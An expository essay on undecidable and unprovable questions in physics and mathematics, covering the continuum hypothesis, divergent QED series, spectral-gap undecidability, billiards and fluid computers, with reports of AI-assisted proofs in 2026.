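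To show that such functions exist, Pitowsky assumed the continuum hypothesis. The hypothesis lets us order the circles so that only countably many come before each one. We then fill in the answers circle by circle. Two circles on a sphere cross in at most two points, so at most countably many points on each new circle already have answers. Together these points take up none of the circle's length, and we can give the rest the right proportion of "up" and "down".

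Ilijas Farah and Menachem Magidor proved in 2012 that ZFC alone can't establish that Pitowsky's functions exist. ZFC can't rule them out either, because it is compatible with the continuum hypothesis, which implies that they exist. Like the learning problem that depends on set theory, this is a question in the language of an empirical science that can't be settled from the standard axioms. The functions also fall outside W, and Feferman listed them as a possible exception to his thesis.

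They probably don't explain any experiment. In any finite batch of electrons whose results are fixed in advance, the rate of agreement averaged over the three pairs of directions is still at least 1/3. To observe 1/4 for all three pairs, physicists would have to keep choosing unrepresentative electrons for each measurement. If we allow that, we can explain the result without the continuum hypothesis.

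Dyson claimed in a review that physics is inexhaustible because mathematics is. In reply, Fallis (2004), in *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, doubts that an experiment could show whether the continuum hypothesis is true. He accepts that some mathematics, such as 2 + 2 = 4, makes testable predictions, but finds it unclear how physicists would test statements about "extremely large and complicated sets of real numbers". Citing Maddy, he adds that continuous space and time may be only a useful idealisation. In the same review, Dyson had called a theory of quantum gravity pointless if nobody could ever observe a single graviton, the particle thought to carry gravity. By that standard, Dyson should not count the continuum hypothesis as physics either.

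If a program can calculate a theory's forecasts, the continuum hypothesis can't change any of them. Gödel proved that the hypothesis is compatible with ZFC by constructing, inside any universe of sets, a smaller one with the same whole numbers in which the hypothesis holds. It follows that if we can prove a statement of arithmetic with the hypothesis, we can also prove it without. Paul Cohen's method of 1963 gives the same result for the negation. So neither assumption lets us prove anything new about what a program will print or whether it will stop.

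This answers Dyson for the continuum hypothesis but not for independent statements of arithmetic, such as the one about the machine that searches ZFC for a contradiction.

### Predictions without proofs

Physicists often make excellent predictions from mathematics that nobody has made rigorous. The best-known case is the strength of the electron as a magnet. Paul Dirac's equation of 1928 gives a simple value for it, and the true value is larger by a factor of about 1.00116. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, gives the excess over 1 as a series in powers of α/π, where α ≈ 1/137 measures the strength of the electric force. It begins

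½(α/π) − 0.328479(α/π)² + 1.181241(α/π)³ − 1.912246(α/π)⁴ + …

| Terms used | Predicted excess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00116140973 |
| 2 | 0.00115963743 |
| 3 | 0.00115965223 |
| 4 | 0.00115965218 |
| Measured value (2023) | 0.00115965218 |

Toichiro Kinoshita and his collaborators also calculated the fifth term, which has contributions from 12,672 diagrams. At this level of precision, the comparison depends mostly on α, because the two best measurements of α disagree in the tenth digit.

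Nobody has proved that the series converges, and Dyson argued in 1952 that it doesn't. If a power series converges for small positive values of α, it also converges for small negative ones. If α were negative, like charges would attract. Empty space would be unstable, because electrons and positrons could appear in pairs and release energy by gathering into separate clumps. We wouldn't expect a convergent series to describe such a world. This is a physical argument, not a proof, but most physicists accept it. They expect the terms to shrink until far into the series and then grow without limit.

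The first terms of a series like this can still give a very accurate result. Leonhard Euler studied 1 − 1!x + 2!x² − 3!x³ + …, which diverges for every x except 0. For x = 1/100, the terms shrink until about the hundredth and then grow. The series comes from expanding a certain integral, and its first hundred terms give the integral's value with an error below 10⁻⁴². We can prove this for Euler's series, but we trust the first few terms of the electron's series because they agree with the measurement.

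This supports the view that science doesn't work by proof. Each term requires a finite calculation, so incompleteness can't affect it. But it also means physicists had tested a procedure for calculating numbers without knowing whether an exact theory lay behind it.

*Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that physicists had long relied on well-tested approximations and simulations of Yang–Mills theory, the basis of our account of the nuclear forces, although nobody had shown that the full quantum theory satisfies a consistent set of axioms. An OpenAI model has now proved that the theory exists. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports that the model produced its argument on 9 September 2026, and that the formal verification, which also covered the theory with quarks, was complete on 16 October.

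A committee chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross examined the proof and explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but not whether "the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's original formal statement was slightly too weak to guarantee that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

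The proof doesn't settle the mass gap, the other half of a million-dollar prize problem. Gluons, which carry the strong force, have no mass in the equations, but the conjecture is that every particle the theory produces has at least some fixed positive mass. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, confirms that this was still unproved on 1 December.

Physicists calculated what happens in particle accelerators without needing an existence proof, and they didn't have to change those calculations when they got one. Rigour matters more for a question like the mass gap. A simulation can estimate the lightest mass on a finite grid, but the conjecture concerns what remains as the grid becomes infinitely large and infinitely fine. 4gravitons notes that without a rigorous theory, physicists had no proof to offer sceptics in a disputed case.

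### Accepting axioms on evidence

If physicists can manage without proof, mathematicians might sometimes do the same. Gödel suggested in 1947 that an axiom could have so many verifiable consequences, and solve so many problems, that we should accept it as we accept a well-established physical theory. Quine reached a similar view because he thought that experiments already test mathematics along with physics.

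Gödel was thinking of axioms that assert the existence of very large infinite sets. Feferman explains that the simplest is roughly that all the sets we can reach with ZFC's operations themselves form a set. From this axiom we can prove that ZFC is consistent, so it implies that a machine searching for a contradiction in ZFC will never find one. A computer could refute that prediction by finding one. Fallis's doubts about testing therefore apply to the continuum hypothesis but not to every axiom about infinite sets.

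Gregory Chaitin, whose theorem limits what a formal system can prove about complexity, concluded that mathematicians should behave more like physicists and adopt useful, well-supported conjectures as new axioms. One of his candidates was the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that certain solutions of an equation all lie on one line, which is equivalent to a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to x can differ from the standard estimate.

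*Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026) reports that more than 12 trillion solutions had been checked, all of them on the line predicted by the Riemann hypothesis. These checks were not conclusive, because the estimate for the number of primes is also too high in every case anyone has checked, but is too low in some others. Mathematicians had better evidence in Pierre Deligne's 1974 proof of a close analogue of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems.

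Chaitin would have been right that the hypothesis was true, as Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof in November 2026 showed. But nobody needed a new axiom, and mathematicians' failure to prove the hypothesis for 167 years was no sign that existing axioms couldn't settle it.

A month earlier, another widely accepted conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, had turned out to be false. It concerns logical formulas with n variables, each true or false. Trying every combination of values to see whether any makes the formula true takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis says that for a standard class of such formulas, the number of steps must grow exponentially with n, whatever method we use. According to 张, hundreds of papers relied on it. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that one of OpenAI's models had disproved it, with a proof that a computer has checked.

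If computer scientists had adopted this hypothesis as an axiom, they would now have an inconsistent system. Instead, they had stated their results in the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard". Those statements remain correct, but we can no longer use them to conclude that the problems are hard. Number theorists had used the Riemann hypothesis in the same way, and its proof turned their conditional results into theorems. Stating a hypothesis as a condition seems better than Chaitin's proposal, because mathematicians get most of the benefit of a new axiom and can keep track of which results depend on it.

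The two hypotheses also had different kinds of support. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had checked trillions of cases and proved a close analogue. The main evidence for the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that nobody had found a faster method, which is weak if people have tried only a few of the possible methods. Part of our evidence that ZFC is consistent is likewise that nobody has found a contradiction.

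Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't remove the need for evidence. No one has read all of its 17 million lines. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes "rigorous human understanding" of the proof as still to come. People accept the theorem because independent checking programs accepted the proof, which is a very reliable observation about what some computers did, but still an observation.

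The axioms the programs use also matter. The proof is in Lean, a language whose axioms are somewhat stronger than ZFC. The Riemann hypothesis is true as long as these axioms are consistent, even if some of them are false. Feferman notes that the hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that every whole number passes a certain test, which a program can carry out. If some number failed, Lean's axioms would be enough to prove that it fails. Since they also prove the hypothesis, they would be inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the axioms can't prove their own consistency. We believe they are consistent partly because many years of use haven't produced a contradiction.

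## Undecidable questions about models of matter and motion

Physicists may need only weak axioms, but even a theory with simple laws can describe a computer. Since the 1980s, researchers have used this to find undecidable questions about bouncing particles, fluids and solid materials.

### Building a computer into a model

Almost all the proofs use the same method. The researcher chooses a family of models, such as all materials that consist of identical particles on a grid, and a property that each model either has or lacks. The main task is then to find a procedure that converts any program into a model in the family that has the property exactly when the program halts. If an algorithm could tell which models have the property, we could use it with this procedure to find out whether any program halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

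The procedure must not depend on knowing whether the program halts. Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, give an example of what could otherwise go wrong. Suppose someone found out whether a program halts and then built a table whose walls send a ball to one region if it does and to another if it doesn't. Predicting where the ball goes would be as hard as the halting problem, but the ball would not be computing anything, and all the difficulty would lie in designing the table.

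The value of an undecidability proof depends on the family of systems it covers. Tachikawa (2022), in *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory*, discusses a 1986 argument by Robert Geroch and James Hartle about the whole of classical mechanics. We can build a computer in classical mechanics, so it follows almost at once that no algorithm can predict, for every classical system, whether it reaches a given outcome. Tachikawa sees "no element of surprise" in this. A narrower family offers fewer parts for building a computer, so a proof about it is harder to find and more informative.

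Physical models rarely look like Turing machines. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues explain that researchers therefore often build something equivalent into the model, such as a tiling puzzle or an equation in whole numbers.

### Tiles that cost energy

The simplest case uses square tiles with a colour on each edge, in a finite number of designs with unlimited copies of each. We place the tiles on a grid without turning them, and touching edges must have the same colour. The problem is to decide whether a given set of designs can cover the infinite plane.

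A single design with a red left edge and a blue right edge can't cover the plane, because two copies don't fit side by side. If we add a design with a blue left edge and a red right edge, and make all the top and bottom edges white, we can cover the plane by alternating the two in each row.

To turn this puzzle into a physical model, we put a particle at each point of a square grid and give it one possible state for each design. Each pair of neighbours whose edges don't match adds one unit of energy. The lowest energy of an L × L block is then zero exactly when the designs can cover that block.

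If the designs cover the plane, the lowest energy is therefore zero at every size. Conversely, if the lowest energy is zero at every size, the designs cover the plane. Zero energy means that a block of each size has a perfect covering, and we can centre all these blocks on the same point. There are only finitely many designs, so infinitely many of the coverings have the same tile at the centre. Infinitely many of those agree on the central 3 × 3 block, and so on outwards. These shared blocks fit together into a covering of the whole plane.

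If the designs can't cover the plane, there is some size, say 50 × 50, at which every block contains a mismatch. A large grid contains many separate blocks of this size, so its lowest energy grows in proportion to its area.

In 1966 Robert Berger proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of tile designs, whether it can cover the plane. His proof builds a Turing machine out of tiles. Each row of tiles represents the tape at one moment, and the row above represents it at the next. The colours on the edges between rows encode the symbols on the tape. Where the machine is reading, the colour also encodes its current state, and the tile there passes the new state to its left or right neighbour. No tile fits above the halting state, so the rows can continue forever only if the machine never halts.

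But the tiles for a blank tape can cover the plane by themselves, so a tiling need not contain a machine. To force machines to appear, Berger used tiles that cover the plane only in patterns that never repeat. Raphael Robinson found a simpler set of such tiles in 1971.

We can calculate the lowest energy of any given block by trying every arrangement. Only the question about all sizes is undecidable.

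### The spectral gap

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) extended this method to a question that physicists often ask about quantum materials. The materials it considers are flat square grids of identical particles. Each particle has a fixed, finite number of levels and interacts only with its nearest neighbours, in the same way everywhere. Three finite tables of numbers describe such a material completely: one for neighbours in a row, one for neighbours in a column, and one for single particles.

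A material is gapped if it has a single lowest-energy state and every other state lies at least a fixed amount above it, however large the grid. It is gapless if, in the infinite-size limit, the possible energies form a continuous range starting at the lowest. This difference determines much of how a material behaves at low temperatures. For example, distant particles in a gapped material are almost uncorrelated, and the gap closes when the material changes phase.

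Some materials are neither gapped nor gapless in this sense, and Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf exclude them. They prove that no algorithm can tell gapped materials from gapless ones, even if each material is guaranteed to be one or the other and any gap is guaranteed to be at least 1, in units where no interaction is stronger than 1.

The proof uses a single universal Turing machine, which can run any program given to it as input. The interaction between the particles encodes the program's number, n, as an angle. If n is 6, which is 110 in binary, the angle is binary 0.110, or three quarters, of a full turn. A standard quantum algorithm called phase estimation can recover these digits exactly if it has enough room. The number of levels per particle therefore doesn't depend on the program.

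An idea of Richard Feynman's then lets physicists store a whole computation in a state that doesn't change. A quantum state can combine many configurations. If the interactions add energy for every violation of the machine's rules, the lowest-energy state is an equal combination of all the steps of the computation, each labelled with its time. When physicists say that the machine "runs" in this material, they mean that the lowest-energy state contains this record. Daniel Gottesman and Sandy Irani had worked out how to construct such a state in a row of particles with the same interaction everywhere.

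The proof adds an energy penalty for the machine's halting state, so the lowest energy rises if the machine halts. However, halting is only one of many steps in the record, and a longer row holds a longer record, so the increase shrinks towards zero as the row grows. With a single machine, the halting and non-halting cases would look the same in the infinite-size limit.

Robinson's tiles solve this problem by forcing a pattern of interlocking squares whose sides are powers of 4, with squares of each size recurring throughout the grid. Each particle holds both a tile and a piece of a computation. A copy of the machine runs along one edge of every square, and the length of the edge limits how long it can run. If the program halts, it halts on every square above a certain size. Each of these squares adds a small amount of energy, and their number grows with the area of the grid, so the total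 energy does too, as it did for tiles that can't cover the plane.

If the program never halts, no square adds this energy. Squares too small to hold all the digits of n add some energy whether or not the program halts, but we can calculate how much and subtract it. After the subtraction, the lowest energy is slightly below zero.

A mismatch in the tile pattern could lower the energy by cutting off some machines before they halt. Cubitt and colleagues prove that each mismatch disturbs the pattern only nearby, and they set the energy penalty for a mismatch high enough that it always exceeds the energy saved.

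The last step turns this difference in energy into a gap. We combine the computing material with a simple gapless material whose lowest energy is zero, and give every particle one more level, "off". When all the particles are off, the energy is 0. When some are on and some are off, it is at least 1. When all are on, the energy is the sum of the two materials' energies.

If the program halts, the states with all particles on have a very high energy in a large grid. The state with all particles off then has the lowest energy, and every other state's energy is at least 1 higher, so the material is gapped. If the program never halts, a state with all particles on has the lowest energy, and the gapless material's continuous range of energies starts there, so the material is gapless. An algorithm that recognised gapped materials would therefore recognise halting programs.

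This last step works for many other properties. Tachikawa points out that we could switch between any two materials we understand, depending on whether the program halts. Almost any property of the lowest state is therefore undecidable for materials of this kind.

### From grids to chains, and one specific material

Cubitt and colleagues didn't know whether their result would also hold for particles in a line. Problems in one dimension are usually easier. For instance, an algorithm can tell whether a set of tiles can fill an infinite line. In a long enough row, some type of tile has to appear twice, and we can repeat the stretch between its two appearances forever. This means no set of tiles can fill a line only in patterns that never repeat, so the proof for grids, which relies on such a set, doesn't carry over.

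In 2020 Johannes Bausch, Cubitt, Angelo Lucia and David Pérez-García found a replacement for the tiles. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) explains how it works. Particles in a special marker state divide the chain into segments, and a copy of the machine runs in each. Every segment lowers the energy by a tiny amount, which shrinks extremely fast as segments get longer. If the machine in a segment doesn't halt, the segment also incurs an energy penalty larger than that reduction.

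If the program halts, the chain has its lowest energy when it is divided into many segments, each just long enough for the machine to halt. Each segment lowers the energy a little, so the total falls without limit as the chain grows. If the program never halts, the penalties keep the energy positive. The chain is therefore gapless if the program halts and gapped if it runs forever, the reverse of what happens in the grid.

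Because the problem is undecidable, there must also be materials for which a given set of axioms can't prove or disprove that a gap exists. The 2015 proof could not identify any, but in a short 2021 note Cubitt showed how to construct one explicitly, using a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms. If we build this program for ZFC into the grid and ZFC is consistent, the program never halts and the material is gapless, but ZFC can't prove this.

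### A single particle among mirrors

In 1990 Cristopher Moore designed a much simpler model that can also compute, with a single moving part. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* compares it to a pinball machine. A player launches a ball from a chosen point at the bottom of a box, and the ball bounces off fixed, curved bumpers, as light would bounce off mirrors, until it comes out or gets trapped inside.

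The ball's position encodes the contents of the tape. For example, we can write the symbols 0 and 1 as the digits 0 and 2 of a number in base 3. A tape with the symbols 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.202, which is 20/27. Multiplying this number by 3 moves every digit one place to the left and brings the next symbol to the front, as if the machine had moved along its tape. A curved mirror can do this multiplication by spreading out a beam of parallel paths, and a mirror that curves the other way reverses it. Moore used two coordinates, one for each half of the tape.

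We can arrange the mirrors to act as a universal Turing machine. The ball then comes out if and only if the program encoded in its starting position halts, so no algorithm can predict for every starting position whether the ball will come out.

Undecidability differs from chaos. Consider the rule "multiply by 3 and drop the whole part", applied repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1. The rule is chaotic because any error triples at each step. An error of one billionth grows larger than the whole interval within 20 steps. But if we know the starting number exactly, we can predict every later number. Starting from 5/7, we get 1/7, 3/7, 2/7, 6/7, 4/7 and then 5/7 again. Any fraction with denominator q leads only to fractions with denominator q, so the sequence must repeat within q steps, and we can work out all of it.

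For some starting positions of Moore's ball, we may never be able to tell that it is trapped, even if we know the position exactly. The starting position can also be a fraction, and we can calculate as many bounces as we like. But bouncing off the mirrors keeps adding new digits to the ball's position, so it need never return to an earlier one. Undecidability affects only questions about the whole future, unlike chaos, which spoils forecasts for particular times.

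Miranda and Ramos proved that a single ball bouncing on a flat table with fixed walls can simulate any Turing machine. Moore had suspected that such a system would be too simple to compute, and later researchers had added more balls, moving walls or a third dimension. Miranda and Ramos's table has a line segment for each state of the machine, and each corridor between segments carries out one of the machine's rules. The ball starts at a right angle to a wall. If the program halts, the ball hits another wall at a right angle and retraces its path. Whether a path repeats is therefore undecidable. The table would be hard to build, because some of its walls have infinitely many wiggles that get ever smaller.

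### Fluids

Questions about the path of a speck drifting in a fluid can also be undecidable. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (2020; journal publication 2021), Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas described a flow that can simulate any Turing machine. Their fluid has no friction and fills a three-dimensional sphere, a curved space with a finite volume and no edge. The current at each point never changes, but a speck drifting with it follows an extremely complicated path. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) states that there are starting points and regions that a program can specify, but for which no algorithm can determine whether the speck will ever enter the region.

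*What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) argues that these fluids don't emulate Turing machines in the full formal sense. This doesn't affect the undecidability, which requires only that the speck reach the region if the machine halts and not otherwise.

Real fluids have viscosity, a kind of internal friction. *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror* (2021) shows that adding viscosity to such a flow limits it to finitely many steps of the computation. The friction slows the current so quickly that the speck travels only a finite distance.

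Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, found steady fluid flows that can compute at any viscosity. They chose the flow and the geometry of the curved space it moves through so that the viscous term in the equations is exactly zero. Because friction never acts on these flows, the result doesn't show that a computation could continue despite friction in an ordinary fluid. Dyhr and colleagues left open whether viscous flows that change over time can compute.

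In October 2026, OpenAI published proofs by one of its models about viscous fluids stirred by an outside force in ordinary flat space. Xie (2026) describes the construction in *What the Machine Invented*. Given any Turing machine and input, a program can compute a smooth force that sets a resting fluid in motion so that a marked particle reaches a fixed region if and only if the machine halts. In one version, the force fades faster than any inverse power of time.

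The outside force makes this much easier. The equations determine the force needed to produce any given flow, so we can choose a flow that computes and then calculate its force. The hard part is keeping the force smooth and describable by a program. A similar theorem about a fluid with no outside force would be more surprising.

Interest in fluids that compute came partly from Terence Tao, who suggested that one might program a fluid to concentrate its energy until the equations for viscous flow break down. Whether they ever break down was an open question with a million-dollar prize. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge settled it on 20 November 2026, with extensive help from AI. They proved that the equations can break down even without an outside force, and their proof comes with about 600,000 lines of computer-checkable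 code.

### Heat, entanglement and supersymmetry

Most isolated systems settle into equilibrium, as when heat spreads through a metal bar until the temperature is even. In 2021 Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto proved that no algorithm can tell, for every quantum system, whether it will do this. Their systems are chains of particles with the same interaction between every pair of neighbours, and they start in a fixed, simple state. The chain's motion carries out a computation, and whether a measurable average settles at its equilibrium value depends on whether the computation halts.

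Another result concerns games for two players who can't communicate. In the best-known game, a referee sends each player a random bit and each replies with a bit. The players win if their replies match, unless both received a 1, in which case they win if their replies differ. The best ordinary strategy wins 75% of the time, but players who share entangled quantum particles can win about 85% of the time. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that no algorithm can estimate entangled players' best chance of winning for every game. Even when that chance is known to be either practically 100% or at most 50%, no algorithm can determine which it is in every case.

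Their proof also answered a question about quantum theory that the mathematician Boris Tsirelson had raised. Physicists can describe two separate laboratories by giving each its own space of quantum states, or by using one space for both and requiring only that the order of measurements in different laboratories makes no difference. Tsirelson asked whether both descriptions allow the same results.

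If the two descriptions gave the same best winning chance for every game, we could estimate that chance with an algorithm. Trying more and more strategies under the first description gives rising lower limits on the chance, and a known series of calculations gives falling upper limits under the second. The limits would then close in on the same value. No algorithm can do this for every game, so the two descriptions must disagree about some game. Physicists hadn't known this about the theory before the undecidability result.

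Tachikawa's own result is about supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between the particles that make up matter and those that carry forces. A theory breaks supersymmetry if it has no state with exactly zero energy. Tachikawa builds theories with one dimension of space and one of time, each containing an equation whose solutions must be whole numbers. One part of the energy is zero only if certain fields have whole-number values, and another part is zero only if these values solve the equation. A theory containing x² + y² = 5 keeps its supersymmetry because the values 1 and 2 solve the equation, while one containing x² + y² = 3 breaks supersymmetry because no whole numbers solve it.

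Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of this kind, whether it has a solution. Therefore no algorithm can tell, for every supersymmetric theory, whether it breaks supersymmetry. Tachikawa also shows that a particular theory breaks supersymmetry exactly when ZFC is consistent, so ZFC can't settle whether that theory does.

### What the proofs leave open

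Each of these theorems shows that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every member of a family. Any method for finding gaps will give a wrong answer, or none, for some material. But it may still work for every material that anyone cares about. Quanta Magazine quotes Shiraishi's advice, "If you think too generally, you will fail," and notes that theorists might be able to calculate the gap of copper.

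The problem is completely solved for some smaller families of models. Sergey Bravyi and David Gosset determined exactly which chains of two-level particles have a gap, provided that the lowest-energy state also minimises the energy of each interaction separately.

Hard individual cases can also be solved. In 1983 Duncan Haldane conjectured that a chain of spin-1 magnetic particles has a gap if each particle tends to point the opposite way from its neighbours. Cubitt and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2015. Computer calculations put the gap at about 0.41, but nobody could prove that there was one. According to Xie, OpenAI's October 2026 release includes a computer-assisted proof that the gap is larger than 0.000479 in every closed ring with an even number of particles, provided there are at least 60. This bound is far below the calculated value, but any fixed positive bound is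 enough to show that there is a gap.

The undecidability of the general problem gives us no reason to think that the mass gap of Yang–Mills theory is independent of the usual axioms.

The theorems also don't establish how common the hard cases are. A family's hard cases could be extremely rare and the problem would still be undecidable. *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* (2026) examines how often the ability to compute appears as one varies the parameter of the logistic map, a simple formula that physicists often use to illustrate chaos. Earlier work examined only whether some system could compute at all.

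### How contrived the models are

The physicist Charles Bennett observed that undecidability, unlike chaos, had not appeared in a "simple, uncontrived physical setting". Perales-Eceiza and colleagues quote him and argue that the situation has changed. The questions are no longer contrived, since physicists want to know whether materials have gaps and whether systems reach equilibrium, but the models that make these questions undecidable are still very contrived.

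Cubitt and colleagues call their materials "highly artificial". They don't say how many levels each particle needs, but they expect the number to be enormous. The spin of an electron, by comparison, has only two. The problem may become decidable below some number of levels.

Their interactions also differ between rows and columns, although many real crystals look the same after a quarter turn. Symmetry can make a problem easier, as it does for some tiling puzzles. In *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2024) proved that the gap remains undecidable when the interactions have this rotational symmetry. But the particles in their model interact in groups of four instead of pairs, and the material still differs from its mirror image.

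The construction for chains depends on an exact balance of energies. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) add a small energy penalty to every marker between segments. However small the penalty, it outweighs the benefit of a marker in all sufficiently long segments. The gap then depends only on whether the program halts within segments up to a certain length, and a finite calculation can determine this. The general problem for chains is still undecidable because it includes the original models, but an arbitrarily small change to this construction avoids the undecidable cases. The tile pattern in the grid is more rigid, and nobody knows of a similarly simple change that would have this effect there.

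Tachikawa also acknowledges the limits of the result on supersymmetry. In the theories it covers, the formula for the energy can contain almost any smooth function, which makes it easy to insert an equation. The theories that particle physicists normally use have three dimensions of space and one of time, and allow only polynomials of degree three or four there. These theories include the Standard Model, and Tachikawa doesn't know whether one could build a Turing machine into them.

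## What the infinite models imply for finite, noisy experiments

The undecidable questions about matter all involve something infinite, such as an endless grid of particles, a ball whose exact position takes infinitely many digits to specify, or a fluid that flows forever. Laboratories contain none of these. Even Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, some of whom proved the spectral gap theorem, write that undecidability is a feature of the mathematical model we use to describe a physical system, "not a feature of the physical system" itself.

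### What a measurement can settle

Physicists who measure a property of a sample get a value even if nobody could have derived it from the model. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues point out that the measurement does not solve an undecidable problem, because the sample is finite and may not match the idealised model. For ten particles with finitely many configurations, the problem is decidable because we can check the configurations one by one. It remains decidable for 10²³ such particles, roughly the number of atoms in ten grams of copper, although nobody could finish checking their configurations.

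The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2020) goes further in *Unpredictability, Undecidability, and Uncomputability*, arguing that uncomputability always comes from something infinite and that nothing real is infinite. We never have to tile an infinite plane, and we never need an algorithm that answers infinitely many questions. If a theory's axioms left a statement unsettled, she would make a measurement and add an axiom that agrees with the outcome, or ignore the statement if it had no observable consequences.

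Astronomers do this with the number of planets. It works less well for the spectral gap, because a measurement concerns one sample of a certain size, while the undecidable question is about what happens as the size grows without limit. If a physicist found a gap in a sample and added "this material has a gap in the infinite-size limit" as an axiom, the axiom might be false. Hossenfelder could reply that we should drop the question about the limit, but physicists routinely rely on such limits. Quanta Magazine gives the example of climate scientists, who treat the ocean as a continuous fluid because nobody can simulate it molecule by molecule.

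Researchers disagree about how much this matters. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, told Quanta that the undecidability results are profound but have "no implications for humans". Cristopher Moore, who designed the ball among mirrors, considers it "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. Hossenfelder accepts that impossibility theorems matter in practice, because they show what scientists can expect of their theories.

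Many infinities in physics are harmless, probably including the one that Majhi (2024) treats as a problem in *The Undecidable Charge Gap and the Oil Drop Experiment*. Textbooks define the electric field at a point as the limit of the force on a test charge there, divided by the charge, as the charge shrinks to zero. Robert Millikan and Harvey Fletcher used electric fields to hold up charged oil drops, and concluded that there is a smallest possible charge. Majhi sees a contradiction, because the definition requires arbitrarily small charges and the experiment shows that there are none. Majhi resolves it by distinguishing what exists in theory from what exists in experiments, and introduces "undecidable charges".

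But the definition doesn't require such charges to exist. By Coulomb's law, a charge Q exerts a force of kQq/r² on a test charge q at distance r. Dividing by q gives kQ/r², whatever q is, so an electron gives the same result as an imaginary charge a thousand times smaller. Physicists take the limit to leave out any effect a large test charge would have by pushing the other charges around. Majhi also separates this notion of undecidability from Turing's. Majhi's notion involves no infinite series of cases, so the paper doesn't bear on whether Turing's theorem limits experiments.

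### Materials that change at a certain size

Physicists usually study the infinite-size limit by simulating larger and larger samples and extrapolating. In *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions* (2015), Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues constructed materials for which this gives completely wrong results. Up to a certain size, every particle in the lowest-energy state has a definite state of its own. Above that size, the lowest-energy states are those of the toric code, a model in which the particles are highly entangled.

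Each particle in these materials has two groups of levels, and mixing the groups raises the energy, so at the lowest energy all the particles use the same group. One group gives the toric code, while the other works like a set of tiles, with a bonus for the tile in one corner that puts the tiling's energy slightly below the toric code's. In the version with seven levels per particle, the tiles form a pattern whose rows repeat after three, four and seven steps. These rows line up in one particular way only once every 84 steps, the smallest number divisible by all three. Bausch and colleagues attached an energy penalty to that alignment. An 84 × 84 grid can avoid the penalty, but a larger one can't, and the toric code then has the lower energy.

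| Levels per particle | Particles along each side at the threshold (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 15 |
| 7 | 84 |
| 8 | 420 |
| 9 | 3.3 × 10⁷ |
| 10 | 5.2 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ |

The last two thresholds come from Turing machines. With n + 4 levels per particle, the tiles can record the run of a machine with n states, and the penalty appears when the machine halts. The threshold is at least BB(n)/√2. The figure for nine levels uses BB(5), which is 47,176,870. For ten levels, Bausch and colleagues used the longest-running six-state machine known at the time. With Kropitz's later machine, the same construction gives a threshold of at least about a power tower of fifteen tens.

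If neighbouring particles were a third of a nanometre apart, a nine-level sample would reach its threshold at about 1.1 centimetres. A physicist could test samples of up to one centimetre, see the same simple behaviour every time, and then see completely different behaviour in a sample of 1.2 centimetres. The physicist couldn't predict the change from the earlier data, because the spectral gap stays the same up to the threshold. The interactions would offer no obvious clue either, since they all have similar strengths.

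There is also no general rule for how large a sample to test. As the number of levels grows, the threshold grows faster than any function a program can compute. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap (short version)* (2015), Cubitt and colleagues note the same problem for the spectral gap, which can suddenly appear or vanish at a size that no algorithm can determine in general. They add that physicists who simulate nuclear forces also extrapolate from finite grids.

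Hossenfelder is still right about the one-centimetre sample. It behaves as a finite system, we can measure that behaviour, and the infinite-size limit is the wrong description of it. But we can't infer how larger samples will behave, even finite ones, from the sizes we have tested. If we did, we would be in the same position as someone who watched Kropitz's machine for years and concluded that it never stops.

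Canio Noce and Alfonso Romano argued in 2022 that no algorithm can recognise every quantum phase transition, because physicists often identify these transitions by a closing spectral gap. Tachikawa found their argument too sketchy to judge. But Perales-Eceiza and colleagues cite a rigorous result of this kind. In 2021, Bausch, Cubitt and James Watson proved that the map of a material's phases can be uncomputable.

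### Finite problems that take too long

Emiliano Ippoliti and Sergio Caprara published an epistemological analysis of the spectral gap theorem in 2021. By Tachikawa's account, they argued that the claim of undecidability is meaningless because a computer can calculate the properties of any finite system of quantum particles. They also claimed that the interactions in Cubitt and colleagues' material depend on the size of the grid. This is wrong, because the same three tables of numbers describe the material at every size.

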